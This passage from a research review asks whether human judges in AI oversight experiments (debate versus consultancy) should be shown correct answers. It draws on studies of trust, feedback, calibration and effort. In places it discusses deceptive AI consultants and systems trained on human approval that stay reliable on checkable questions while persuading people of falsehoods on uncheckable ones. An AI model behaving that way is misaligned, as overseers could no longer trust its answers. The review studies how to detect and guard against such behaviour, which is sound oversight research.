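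In another experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. People then relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect. Revealing a model's overall accuracy can therefore replace a misleading impression of it without revealing any individual answer. But judges cannot tell from this figure which predictions to doubt, and people who learn that a model is accurate may follow its errors too.

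In a third experiment, with 402 people, Lu and Yin varied how sure people felt when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed with it. Feeling sure when they disagreed made people rely on the model less, but only if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it.

### Trust after seeing correct answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared advisers with good and bad records more directly. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. On the first four, helpful advisers always argued for the right answer and unhelpful ones for the wrong answer. Both types agreed with the participant on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two, so participants could not tell from agreement whether an adviser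 was helpful. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to this last question.

| Participants | Last question | Correct answers shown | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 128 students | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
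| 106 students | The one they were most confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 97 students | The one they were most confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from experiments that Jones and colleagues ran at different times, so other differences between the groups could have affected the comparison. The last two rows come from one experiment with random assignment, and they confirm the pattern. Participants who saw the correct answers trusted the helpful adviser much more than the unhelpful one. When participants didn't see the answers, an adviser's record made no significant difference, and one who had been wrong four times out of four persuaded people about as easily as one who had always been right.

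In the randomised experiment, however, the adviser's last argument was always for the wrong answer. Participants who had seen a helpful adviser proved right four times were more likely to give up a correct belief than those who had never seen an answer (67% against 38%). With about 50 people in each group, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing the answers made people less likely to be misled by the adviser with a bad record, but more likely to be misled by the one with a good record. Averaged over the two advisers, about 44% of people gave up a correct belief when they had seen answers, and about 43% when they had not.

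An overseer faces a similar risk if an AI system is reliable on questions people can check but wrong on an important one they cannot. Each correct answer she sees gives her another reason to believe the system next time, so she needs to be able to evaluate its argument as well as its track record.

There is little sign that participants learned to do this. In the experiment with 123 students, those with a helpful adviser accepted 96% of its false answers to the last question. Others in the randomised experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no argument to evaluate. When they also saw the correct answers, 25% adopted the hint if its source had a good record and 6% if it had a bad one. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between hints and conversations in the effect of the source's record, although a secondary measure based on confidence suggested a larger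 effect in conversations (p = 0.049). Participants may have learned only whether to follow the source.

People who never saw the correct answers had some ability to recognise false arguments. When the adviser argued against their view on the first four questions of the randomised experiment, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true, but only 48% of the time if it was false. They resisted the unhelpful adviser fairly often but kept trusting it, apparently because nothing confirmed that they had been right to resist.

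Judges may also draw different conclusions from the same correct answers when the adviser is human. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers and showed everyone the correct answers. GPT-5's success rate on the last question rose from 55% after a mixed record to 90% after a perfect one. The human advisers' rate rose from 45% to 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question, so specialists might have gained more from a good record. Still, researchers who use human experts in place of AI systems may underestimate how much judges would trust an AI system after seeing it proved right.

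A judge's trust in an adviser can also affect her confidence in herself. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI system that displayed its confidence, and 40 alone again. Half of the conditions included immediate feedback on whether each decision was correct. The researchers also varied whether the AI system acted as an adviser, an equal partner or the decision-maker under human supervision.

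People's confidence was still shifted towards the AI system's in their final solo predictions, but less so when they had received immediate feedback. The feedback presumably helped because it showed people how well they were performing, so they relied less on the system's confidence.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these lessons assume that the answer key is correct. Michael and colleagues took their questions from a reading test. After each session, they asked the debaters, who had read the whole story, to rate the key's answer from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). Debaters gave a 3 (totally ambiguous or arguable) in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%.

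If a judge has a 50% chance of matching the key on each arguable question, she loses about five percentage points on those questions and roughly another three on answers that look wrong. Michael and colleagues therefore estimate that even an excellent judge could match the key only about 92.5% of the time. Human debate, at 84%, was 8.5 points below this estimated ceiling and 16 points below a perfect score.

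The true ceiling may be higher than 92.5% because people can guess what a question writer had in mind. The two best judges matched the key in all 36 of their human debates combined. If each had been limited to 92.5% accuracy, they would have done this only about 6% of the time, though picking the best judges afterwards makes such a run less surprising. The researchers blamed a faulty question or answer for only 13% of the mistaken human debates, or about three sessions, whereas a 92.5% ceiling would imply about 12 such sessions in 154 debates.

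Michael and colleagues asked judges to decide which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and explained how the questions had been written. This gave judges good reason to guess at the writer's choice, and they could improve by learning what kinds of mistakes these writers make. The researchers note that this would not help someone using an AI debate system to answer their own question. If that question is ambiguous, the right reading depends on the person's situation and reasons for asking.

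A wrong answer in the answer key does the most damage when researchers reveal it to the judge. Suppose the debaters' quotations clearly support answer A, and the judge gives A a 90% probability, but the key says B. Under the scoring rule in this experiment, she scores −3.32 instead of −0.15, leaving aside the penalty for extra rounds. She then has to explain why she was wrong, although her reasoning was sound. She may decide that she put too much weight on quotations, and trust the more eloquent debater next time.

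This problem especially affects good judges because they make few real mistakes. Suppose 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to which questions a judge finds hard. If a judge chooses the true answer 84% of the time, about 14% of the mistakes marked against her are errors in the key, compared with about 37% if she chooses it 95% of the time. A more accurate judge should therefore change her strategy less after an apparent mistake.

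Errors in the answer key can also make a judge look overconfident. If they limited measured accuracy to 92.5%, feedback would show a judge who was always right and always said 99% to be overconfident by 6.5 percentage points. She could then improve her score by lowering her confidence in true answers. This may account for some of the overconfidence that Michael and colleagues measured at the top of the confidence scale, but probably not all of it, since judges are likely to have felt less sure about ambiguous questions.

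## Motivation and effort

Seeing the correct answers could also improve a judge's work by making her try harder. She has to read both sides closely, compare quotations and decide whether to ask another question. If she never finds out how she did, she may start to skim. This is a plausible reason to reveal answers even when they teach her nothing about later questions, but feedback can also make people work less.

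Michael and colleagues justified giving judges feedback as a way to improve their strategy, not their motivation. Neither they nor the teams led by Bowman, Khan, Carro and Recchia compared the effort of judges who saw the correct answers with that of judges who did not. The evidence on effort therefore comes from other tasks, such as labelling images online.

### Answers, scores, ranks and pay

After a question, a judge may learn the correct answer, her score, her rank among the other judges and how much she has earned. Each could raise or lower her effort for different reasons.

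| What the judge receives | Why she might work harder | Why she might work less |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | She is curious, and knows she will see her careless mistakes | Repeated errors make effort seem pointless |
| Score | She has a target to beat | One terrible score has already ruined her average |
| Rank | She wants to overtake someone or keep her place | She is too far behind to catch up, or comfortably ahead |
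| Pay for accuracy | Careful work earns more | The extra money is too little for the trouble |

Michael and colleagues' judges saw the correct answers and earned an hourly wage that did not depend on their scores. Participants in the blood cell experiment also saw the correct answers, but they had a chance of a bonus based on their accuracy. If a study introduces answers and a bonus together and judges then spend longer on each question, the researchers cannot attribute the extra time to the answers, because the bonus alone might have caused it.

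Researchers could separate the effects of answers, scores, ranks and pay by switching each on or off independently, which gives 16 combinations. With ten judges in each combination, 80 would see the answers and 80 would not, and the two groups would be balanced on scores, ranks and pay. Each score would have to cover a batch of questions, because when a question has only two options, a score for that question alone usually reveals the answer.

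Researchers would also need to measure effort separately from accuracy, since seeing correct answers can teach judges and so improve their accuracy even if they don't try harder. They could record how long judges spend, how many questions they ask and how many judges drop out. They could also ask judges to rate their own effort. *To Each Their Own* (2025), an experiment on how online workers respond to information about their peers, had workers rate their effort and motivation from 0 to 10 and told them that their ratings would not affect their pay.

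### How often feedback backfires

In psychology, a feedback intervention gives people information about how well they are doing a task. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) is a meta-analysis, which combines results from earlier studies, in this case 607 effects and 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person ahead of about 66% of those without feedback. But in more than a third of the comparisons, people who received feedback did worse.

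Chance cannot explain that many failures. With about 39 observations per comparison, a true effect of 0.41 would appear negative only about 10% of the time. The effect of feedback must therefore have varied widely between settings. The Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa) reports that several other meta-analyses also found highly variable effects.

Kluger and DeNisi (1998), in *Feedback Interventions*, explain the variation by where feedback directs attention. People compare their results with a goal and try to close the gap, but they can attend to only a few gaps at once. A judge who learns that she was wrong may think about which quotation misled her. Or she may wonder whether she is bad at judging, which takes concentration away from the next question and may upset her. In the meta-analysis, praise and destructive criticism, which tend to draw attention to the self, were associated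 with smaller benefits from feedback.

If this is right, showing judges their rank is riskier than showing them the correct answer, because a rank prompts them to compare themselves with others, while an answer at least gives them something to think about in the question. The meta-analysis doesn't settle this, because it combines many kinds of feedback. One kind, similar to an answer key, came from a mechanical device that showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were correct. According to Kluger and DeNisi, its inventor found that it usually improved learning but sometimes impaired it, for example when students were learning Russian vocabulary.

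Kluger and DeNisi also found that feedback helped more when a task was simple or familiar, so the people who most need it may benefit least. Feedback may therefore do less for judges of debates about unfamiliar subjects. Kluger and DeNisi recommend combining feedback with a goal set in advance, which should keep attention on the task. An oversight researcher might ask judges to identify the best evidence against the answer they favor before deciding, then tell them whether they did.

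### Experiments on feedback and effort

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which only some participants learned whether each of their judgments was right. With this feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% per trial (p < 0.001), so someone with a 50% chance on one trial would have about a 63% chance ten trials later. The odds did not change significantly without feedback.

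The effect of feedback looks more like learning than increased effort. If the people without feedback had been losing interest, their accuracy should have fallen over time, but the slight downward trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Among those with feedback, slower responses were no more likely to be correct. Haddara and Rahnev found that feedback did not improve accuracy, which is further evidence against a large effect on effort.

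*Automatic, But Not Autonomous* gives some evidence that feedback sustains attention. Participants did a demanding visual task alongside a movement task, and their accuracy on the visual task fell sharply when the experimenters introduced a distraction. Accuracy recovered fully from a drop of 23 percentage points in the experiment with feedback after every trial, but stayed below its starting level in an earlier experiment without feedback. However, direct comparisons between the two groups did not establish a difference.

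The evidence that ranks affect effort is stronger. For *Rankings and Social Tournaments*, Barankay (2011) hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to answer questions about photographs of walls and pavements. He paid them 5 cents per picture regardless of accuracy. He then invited 284 of them back and, in the invitation, told a random half how they ranked for accuracy.

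Of the people who saw their rank, 42% returned, compared with 62% of those who did not. Among those who returned, people who had seen their rank completed 15.3 pictures on average, and the others completed 19.6. Counting everyone invited, people who saw their rank completed about half as many pictures, roughly 6 each instead of 12.

The workers had little reason to stay after a disappointing rank, since they could pick another job from the website. Judges who have agreed to a fixed number of sessions can't leave so easily, although they can still stop trying. Barankay's main results are also about how much work people did, whereas oversight researchers care more about how carefully judges consider each question.

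Other experiments found the opposite. *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* reports that ranking improved performance among university students and full-time employees, especially those more willing to take risks. Barankay also cites a 2010 laboratory experiment by Charness and colleagues in which people did better after learning their rank. Michael and colleagues' leaderboard could therefore have increased or reduced their judges' effort.

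Asking judges whether they want feedback is a poor way to decide whether to give it. In Barankay's survey, about three quarters of workers said they wanted to know how they ranked. But when he advertised two otherwise identical jobs, 76 people chose the one that promised a rank and 254 chose the other. *Impact of feedback generation and presentation on self-monitoring behaviors*, a review of health programmes, found a similar gap between liking feedback and acting on it. Participants in seven studies rated their feedback highly, but the three studies that compared dropout rates between different kinds of feedback found no difference.

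### Discouragement and hedging

Hard questions produce runs of errors even when a judge is doing useful work. A judge who is right 60% of the time has a 56% chance of making at least three mistakes in a row somewhere in 20 questions, and a judge who is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance. A judge who is shown every correct answer will notice these runs and may conclude that trying is pointless.

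Researchers have not shown that bad news in particular has this effect. Kluger and DeNisi found no average difference between the effects of feedback about failure and feedback about success. Barankay could not show that learning their rank affected workers in the top ten differently, though he had little data to detect a difference.

A demanding standard may drive people away without making those who stay more careful. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) describes an experiment that required online workers to be either 96% or 70% accurate and varied how transparent the requirement was. Neither the level nor the transparency of the requirement affected accuracy, but both strongly affected how many tasks people completed. Workers who faced the high requirement with high transparency dropped out fastest at the start.

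This kind of dropout could distort a comparison between protocols. Judges using the weaker protocol would see more of their answers marked wrong, so more of them might give up or stop reading closely. Their accuracy would then fall further, and the measured gap would reflect discouragement as well as how much each protocol helped. Hiding the correct answers from judges would prevent this distortion.

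Judges who stay might also hedge, giving both answers 50% instead of working through the arguments. Some scoring rules make this attractive. Under Michael and colleagues' rule, a judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A well-calibrated judge who always continues for four extra rounds and finishes 76% confident averages about −0.80 for her answers, minus 0.20 for the rounds, so she also scores about −1. If past mistakes have convinced her that she can't do better than 76%, she has nothing to gain by continuing.

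Michael and colleagues' judges showed little sign of retreating in this way, since they kept making overconfident judgments even when hedging would have scored better. However, most were debaters or researchers, who may have been more persistent than people hired for a few sessions.

The size of the penalties may matter too. In *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, Greenberg (2018) draws on experience of building an online programme that scores people immediately after each prediction. He recommends limiting how much people can lose on one question, because they may lose motivation if they feel they cannot recover. Michael and colleagues' rule has no such limit. Over 22 sessions, about the average for their judges, one wrong answer given with 99% confidence would lower a judge's average score by 0.3 points.

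Greenberg also prefers rules that give zero points for complete uncertainty, and notes that this lets people skip questions by answering 50%. That is convenient in a practice programme, but judges in an oversight experiment would probably skip the hardest questions, where researchers most need to know whether a protocol helps. He based his recommendations on user testing, not on an experiment that compared people's motivation under different rules.

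### Sustaining effort without revealing answers

Researchers can pay judges for accuracy using an answer key that the judges never see. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), workers looked for differences in 20 pairs of images. The researchers told them the rules for earning a $1 bonus before they started, and could then score their work by counting correct answers. An oversight researcher could do the same and pay everyone at the end, so that no payment reveals an individual answer.

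Judges may try harder if they know that someone will check their work. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), online workers marked points on images, and the quality of their work was 7.2% lower if they knew that nobody would check it. More of these workers also quit, and the researchers presume that those who left would have done especially poor work, so the effect on effort may be larger. The experiment was about whether work feels meaningful, and part of the decline may have come from a sense that the work was pointless. Still, researchers can truthfully tell judges that they will check every judgment, even if they don't show them the results.

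Paying judges for accuracy has two weaknesses in oversight experiments. First, it works only if extra effort produces better answers. The image task was chosen partly for this reason, since people who look longer should spot more differences. In contrast, the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study did research online but were no more accurate than GPT-4 alone. Second, it rewards judges for always agreeing with an AI system that is usually right. To encourage checking, researchers could pay more for catching the system's errors, but they would also have to penalise judges for rejecting its correct answers.

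A score for each block of questions gives judges a target without marking individual answers right or wrong. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff improved people's calibration with summaries, but did not test whether the summaries also made people work harder. Barankay's results are a reason to show each judge her own record without ranking her against others.

Researchers could also promise to reveal all the answers after the study. A curious judge could look forward to seeing them, and one who dislikes being wrong would know that she will eventually learn of her mistakes. The answers would come too late to help her in the study, so any change in her judgments would have to come from the promise itself. None of these experiments tested such a promise. Researchers could test one by making it to a random half of their judges and comparing how long the two groups spend, how many questions they ask and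 how many of them finish.

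## Overseers who will have no answer key

Judges in oversight experiments stand in for people who will supervise AI systems on questions that nobody has answered yet. Michael and colleagues revealed every answer to their judges, but conceded that people who use debate in practice may not get such feedback. The case for withholding answers combines three claims that need separate tests.

| Claim | Experiment that could support it |
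|---|---|
| Feedback makes judges better than real overseers will be | Show the answers to a random half of the judges and compare accuracy |
| Feedback helps one protocol more than another, and so may change their ranking | Do the same under both protocols and compare the gains |
| Confidence learned on checkable questions is misplaced on uncheckable ones | Train judges with answers on one kind of question, then test them without answers on another kind |

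### Better judges and different rankings

If feedback raises accuracy from 79% to 84%, an experiment that reveals answers overstates by five points how accurate the protocol would be without them. This matters to anyone deciding whether the protocol is accurate enough to rely on, but less to a researcher who only wants to know which of two protocols is better, since feedback might raise both scores equally.

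In related experiments, feedback helped people recognise AI-generated text but did not help Haddara and Rahnev's participants tell whether a grid held more Xs or Os. Settling whether feedback makes overseers more accurate would take a large study. If accuracy is around 80%, researchers need about 2,000 independent judgments, half of them by people who see the answers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain. Khan and colleagues' main test had 987 judgments, and those were not independent because each person made 47 of them.

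A change in ranking would be more serious, because it could lead developers to choose the wrong protocol. For example, judges without feedback might be right in 78% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Feedback might teach them how deceptive consultants behave, raising their accuracy in consultancy to 82%. Their accuracy in debate might rise only to 80%, because the opposing debater was already exposing most of the lies. Consultancy would then look better, although overseers without an answer key would do better with debate. Feedback could also favor debate, since most people are unfamiliar with debates and may have more to learn about judging them.

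To detect a five-point difference between the gains under two protocols, researchers would need about 8,000 judgments, four times as many as for a single gain. Existing results offer some indirect reassurance, since they give no sign that debate beats consultancy only when judges see the answers. Debate won by 10 points among Michael and colleagues' human experts, whose judges saw every answer, and by 10 points in Khan and colleagues' main test, where judges saw none. In Carro and colleagues' single-session experiment, accuracy was about 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy. The three experiments differ in so many ways that the similar gaps could be a coincidence. In Michael and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4, however, consultancy came out two points ahead, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Feedback is most likely to change the ranking of protocols that are this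 close.

### Confidence on questions nobody can check

A judge who has learned on solved problems that she can trust her 90% ratings may keep giving them on unsolved ones. The unsolved problems are harder, and the AI system may also behave differently on them. Developers can train a system against correct answers where they have them, but elsewhere they may have only human approval, which can reward convincing falsehoods as well as truths. The system could then be reliable on every question used to train the judge but persuasive without being reliable on the unsolved questions she was being prepared to judge.

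Researchers cannot test this claim directly, because scoring a judge's confidence requires an answer key. They can only train judges on one kind of checkable question, test them on another, and assume that the training transfers similarly to uncheckable questions.

*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) reports a small test of this kind with 54 students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering. For each general knowledge question, participants gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the true value. Afterwards, 25 of them received a graph of their calibration, a plot of their ranges against the true answers, and advice on giving wider ranges. Everyone then took another general knowledge test and a test on petroleum engineering.

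In the group with feedback, the share of ranges that contained the true value rose from 42% to 59% on general knowledge, but was only 50% on petroleum engineering. Compared with the group's starting point of 42%, about half of the improvement carried over to the new subject. But participants without feedback did about equally well on petroleum engineering, so compared with them, none of the improvement carried over.

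The comparison between groups is weak. Of the people who got no feedback, 72% had already taken a course that covered calibration, compared with 40% of those who got feedback. The researchers also moved two people who failed a quiz on the feedback into the group without feedback. They conclude only that any transfer was far from complete, which is consistent with the limited transfer in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training study.

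Babadimas and colleagues suspect that participants didn't recognise that a petroleum question called for the same skill, even though it asked for the same kind of range. They mention a 1961 study by Adams and Adams in which training on several tasks improved calibration on an untrained task, though by less than on the trained ones. Varied practice may therefore help judges apply what they learn more widely. Babadimas and colleagues also describe a 1999 study by Bornstein and Zickafoose in which training on general knowledge made people less overconfident about their eyewitness memories but didn't improve their calibration or resolution. A habit of caution seems to carry over more easily than the ability to recognise what one knows.

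### Mathematics with and without machine-checked proofs

Many questions can be checked only in part. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased AI model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a mathematical argument, as described in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

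A Lean proof works much like an entry in an answer key, because the reader can know the argument is valid without following it. She still has to check that the theorem in the Lean file matches the one in the manuscript. Without a Lean proof, she has to judge the argument itself, and even specialists may struggle to do that. Infobae reports that a colleague of Monash University professor Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

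OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, all three came from a group of papers without Lean proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 other papers and said its own audit had found the problems. Infobae, however, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

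A mathematician could train as an overseer by reading a manuscript, stating the probability that its main theorem is correct, and then looking up whether the proof had passed the check. If she practiced on the release's checked results, every theorem would be correct, because the release does not list a proof as checked if it failed.

Out of every 100 such results, 42 might have Lean proofs and be correct, while 6 of the other 58 contain serious errors. A mathematician who started with no idea how reliable the model was, and then saw that all 42 results with proofs were correct, could reasonably expect about 98% of the rest to be correct. The true figure would be about 90%, because the sample she saw left out the failures.

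Practice on this material would also need to include some failed attempts. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. His reason is scientific openness, but the model's failed attempts could also serve as practice material if someone could say what was wrong with them.

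The withdrawals also show how a judge can find out later whether she was right. Someone who had approved all three manuscripts on the first day would have learned of her mistake on the second. But her three mistakes had a single cause, so she would have learned less about her judgment from them than from three unrelated mistakes. Manuscripts that OpenAI has not withdrawn are harder to learn from, because they may be correct or nobody may have checked them closely.

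### What real overseers might learn from

An employer could train overseers on solved problems before giving them unsolved ones. Old exam questions, repaired software bugs and forecasts whose outcomes are now known would supply plenty. Any organisation that takes oversight seriously would do this, so an experiment that withholds every answer tests judges who are less prepared than real overseers would be. If those judges were inaccurate, developers could abandon a protocol that would have worked.

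This is a convincing argument for revealing answers during practice. It does not justify revealing them after each study judgment, because those judgments represent the overseer's work after training. It also does not show whether her confidence will be justified on the job, because that depends on whether what she learned on solved problems carries over.

Overseers will learn some answers later, when software they approved crashes, a forecast comes due, or another laboratory fails to reproduce a result. Someone who supervises AI systems for years could learn a great deal this way, so an experiment that gives judges no feedback may underestimate how well overseers will do. But this feedback mostly reveals errors that cause visible trouble. A program with a hidden security flaw looks like a success until somebody exploits it. Feedback may also arrive after the developer has replaced the AI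 system, when what the overseer learns about its behaviour is out of date.

Studies of untrained judges are unrealistic in other ways, whether or not they withhold answers. A member of the public who judges one debate for a small payment has no experience of the job, no colleagues to consult and no responsibility for the result. Withholding the answer makes her resemble a professional overseer only in that one respect. A few weeks of feedback might even make her more like a professional by partly making up for her lack of experience.

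That last argument assumes that overseers gain roughly the same skills from years of work without seeing the correct answers as judges gain from weeks of practice with them. Experience without answers may teach people to read faster and ask better questions, but they cannot learn from it how often they are wrong. An experiment could have one group of judges practise with answers and another practise for much longer without them, then test both groups without answers.

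### What survives when feedback stops

Researchers who study how people learn movements have worked on a similar problem for decades. In a typical experiment, someone tries to push a lever to a target and hears how far off she was. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter (1984), in *Knowledge of results and motor learning*, pointed out that her score during practice reflects both what she has learned and the help she is still getting from the feedback. To measure learning alone, the experimenter has to test her without the feedback.

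Their review proposed the guidance hypothesis. Frequent feedback guides the learner towards the right movement, but she may come to depend on it and do worse when it stops. Someone who hears "ten centimetres too far" after every push can simply push ten centimetres less next time. If she gets feedback after only half her pushes, she has to pay attention to how the others felt.

Winstein and Schmidt (1990) found support for this with an arm movement task in *Reduced frequency of knowledge of results enhances motor skill learning*. People who received feedback on half of their practice attempts did about as well during practice as people who received it on every attempt, and they did better on a test without feedback a day later.

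Later work weakened the case for reducing feedback. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) had people practise on a ski simulator, a more demanding task than moving a lever. Constant feedback worked better than feedback half of the time, even in a later test without feedback. A 2022 meta-analysis by McKay and colleagues did not find a reliable benefit from giving feedback less often.

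The guidance hypothesis also fits oversight poorly in some ways. A person pushing a lever repeats nearly the same movement, and the feedback shows her in which direction she missed and by how much. The correct answer to one debate does not show a judge how to correct her judgment of the next one. She can rely on it in a cruder way, by trusting the AI system more when it turns out to be right and less when it turns out to be wrong. When the answers stop, she can no longer adjust her trust this way. The person at the lever can still see and feel her arm move, but the judge has only clues such as contradictions and missing evidence.

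The advice to test people without feedback applies to oversight whether or not the guidance hypothesis is correct. Michael and colleagues never tested their judges this way, so nobody knows how much of the judges' 84% accuracy in human debates would have remained if they had stopped being shown the correct answers.

Several of the experiments on judgment did include a period without answers.

| Experiment | Before the answers stopped | Afterwards | Resemblance to judging arguments |
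|---|---|---|---|
| Babadimas and colleagues | One report on 30 range estimates | Better ranges on general knowledge, little or no benefit in petroleum engineering | Low: no adviser and no arguments |
| White blood cells | 100 correct answers, then 100 AI predictions | Better calibration only in the group that had seen a cautious model's probabilities | Some: an AI adviser, but no arguments |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | Income predictions with an AI system, with immediate feedback in half of the conditions | Confidence still shifted towards the AI system's, but less after feedback | Some: an AI adviser that displayed its confidence |
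| Khan and colleagues | Initial training with feedback | 88% accuracy in debates | High: judges read opposing arguments |

Khan and colleagues' experiment is the closest match, but every judge had the same training, so we can't tell from their 88% accuracy how much of their skill came from the feedback. Comparing their accuracy in the first and last weeks of the main test would help show whether that skill was fading, as long as the questions and debaters stayed equally difficult.

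Li, Yang and colleagues compared people with and without earlier feedback, but only on 40 predictions made right after the feedback ended. Participants made these predictions alone. An overseer would keep hearing from the AI system after the answers stopped, so the system's influence on her confidence could keep growing.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind from wicked learning environments in *Educating Intuition* (2001). In a kind environment, people get prompt and accurate feedback on their judgments, so they learn the right lessons from experience. Weather forecasters are a standard example. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing, late or misleading, and people can become confident in a false rule through experience.

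One of Hogarth's examples is a physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for detecting typhoid before patients had symptoms. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and did not wash his hands between them. Many of those he diagnosed fell ill because he had infected them, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, refine the distinction by separating the setting where people learn from the setting where they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches. An oversight experiment that reveals correct answers immediately can therefore be kind for a judge who will face more questions of the same sort and wicked for one who will go on to unsolved problems with a different AI system, even though the answers are equally accurate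 in both cases.

Real oversight could also be a wicked learning environment because of how supervisors choose what to check. For example, an overseer might accept her confident judgments and send only the doubtful ones to specialists, who later tell her whether she was right.

| Stated confidence | Judgments | Correct | What happens | Does she learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 (85%) | She accepts them | No |
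| 60% | 60 | 42 (70%) | Specialists check them | Yes |

She learns from the specialists' reports that she was right on 70% of the judgments she rated at 60%. She concludes that she is too cautious and raises her confidence in all her judgments. But she was overconfident where it mattered most, among the answers she accepted. She expected two errors there and made six. If she now accepts more answers, she will also see fewer outcomes.

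Michael and colleagues' judges showed the same pattern of errors in human debates, but they got feedback on every session, so they could in principle have noticed it. An overseer who checks only the judgments she doubts gets plenty of accurate feedback, but none of it covers her worst problem, the errors she makes when she is confident.

### Underconfident analysts

People without regular feedback do not always become overconfident. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. The analysts were very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but they expressed more doubt than their record justified. They were more underconfident when forecasts were harder, whereas hard questions in laboratory experiments usually produce overconfidence, and when forecasts mattered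 more to policy. A larger follow-up study by Mandel and Barnes also found underconfidence.

According to Kelly and Mandel, intelligence analysts do not receive timely or comprehensive feedback on their performance, and some receive none. If a lack of feedback always led to overconfidence, these analysts should have been overconfident.

Fear of blame may explain why the analysts were not overconfident. An analyst who says that an event is almost certain looks foolish if it does not happen, while one who says it is likely can defend herself either way. Kelly and Mandel expected analysts to be overconfident in their experiment, where these pressures were largely absent. A lasting habit of caution may explain why they were still underconfident on true-or-false questions, but the same habit should have led them to give wider ranges, and their ranges were too narrow.

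The forecasts do not show that a lack of feedback causes underconfidence, because Mandel and Barnes had no comparison group of analysts who received regular feedback. The analysts also knew the outcomes of many of their forecasts, since they would notice, for example, whether a government in the region they followed had fallen. But they lacked a tally of how often events they had called 80% likely took place. An overseer of AI systems might not even learn the individual outcomes. Not all analysts are underconfident, either. Kelly and Mandel cite a 1975 study that found a small but consistent overconfidence among American analysts who forecast military events.

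Whether an overseer is overconfident or underconfident may depend as much on the consequences of her mistakes as on whether she sees the correct answers. If her employer blames her for approving a false answer but never for rejecting a true one, she has good reason to express doubt. Judges in experiments rarely face such consequences, so those who never see the answers may be overconfident even though overseers in the same position at work would be underconfident.

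## Designs that withhold, delay or ration answers

Besides revealing every answer or none, researchers can stop revealing answers after practice, give judges only summaries, make them wait, or reveal a random share of the answers.

| Design | Question it can answer | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Answer after every judgment | How well do judges do while they are still learning from the answer key? | Judges change while researchers are measuring them |
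| Answers in practice, then a test without them | How well do trained judges do once the answers stop? | If all judges train alike, nobody can tell what the answers contributed |
| Block summaries without individual answers | Can judges improve by knowing only their record? | A summary of a short block is mostly noise |
| Answers after a delay | Can judges learn from outcomes that arrive late? | Judges may have forgotten their reasoning |
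| Answers to a random fraction of questions | How well do judges do with occasional spot checks? | Each judge sees few answers |
| Answers only after the whole study | How well do judges do with no answers at all? | A misunderstanding can last the whole study |
| One judgment per person | How well do newcomers do at their first attempt? | It shows nothing about practice and needs many people |

### Stopping the answers after practice

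Revealing the answer after every judgment is the easiest design to run, but it mixes early judgments with ones made after the judge has seen many answers. Researchers can track how accuracy changes by giving each judge the questions in a different random order and plotting accuracy against the number of answers already seen. The plot can't show that the answers caused any improvement, because judges also improve as they get used to the task.

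An experiment can show judges the correct answers only during practice, so that every scored judgment comes from someone with the same training. For example, a judge might see the answers to 20 practice questions and then judge 20 more without seeing the answers. Khan and colleagues stopped giving feedback after practice, but they gave all their judges the same training. A second group that practised for just as long without answers would have shown how much the answers helped.

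Researchers also have to decide how much the test should differ from the practice. The smallest change is to use new stories with the same AI consultant, but a judge could then do well partly because she has learned how often that consultant is wrong. Switching to a different AI model tests whether she has learned anything about consultants in general, and switching to a harder subject puts her closer to the position of a real overseer.

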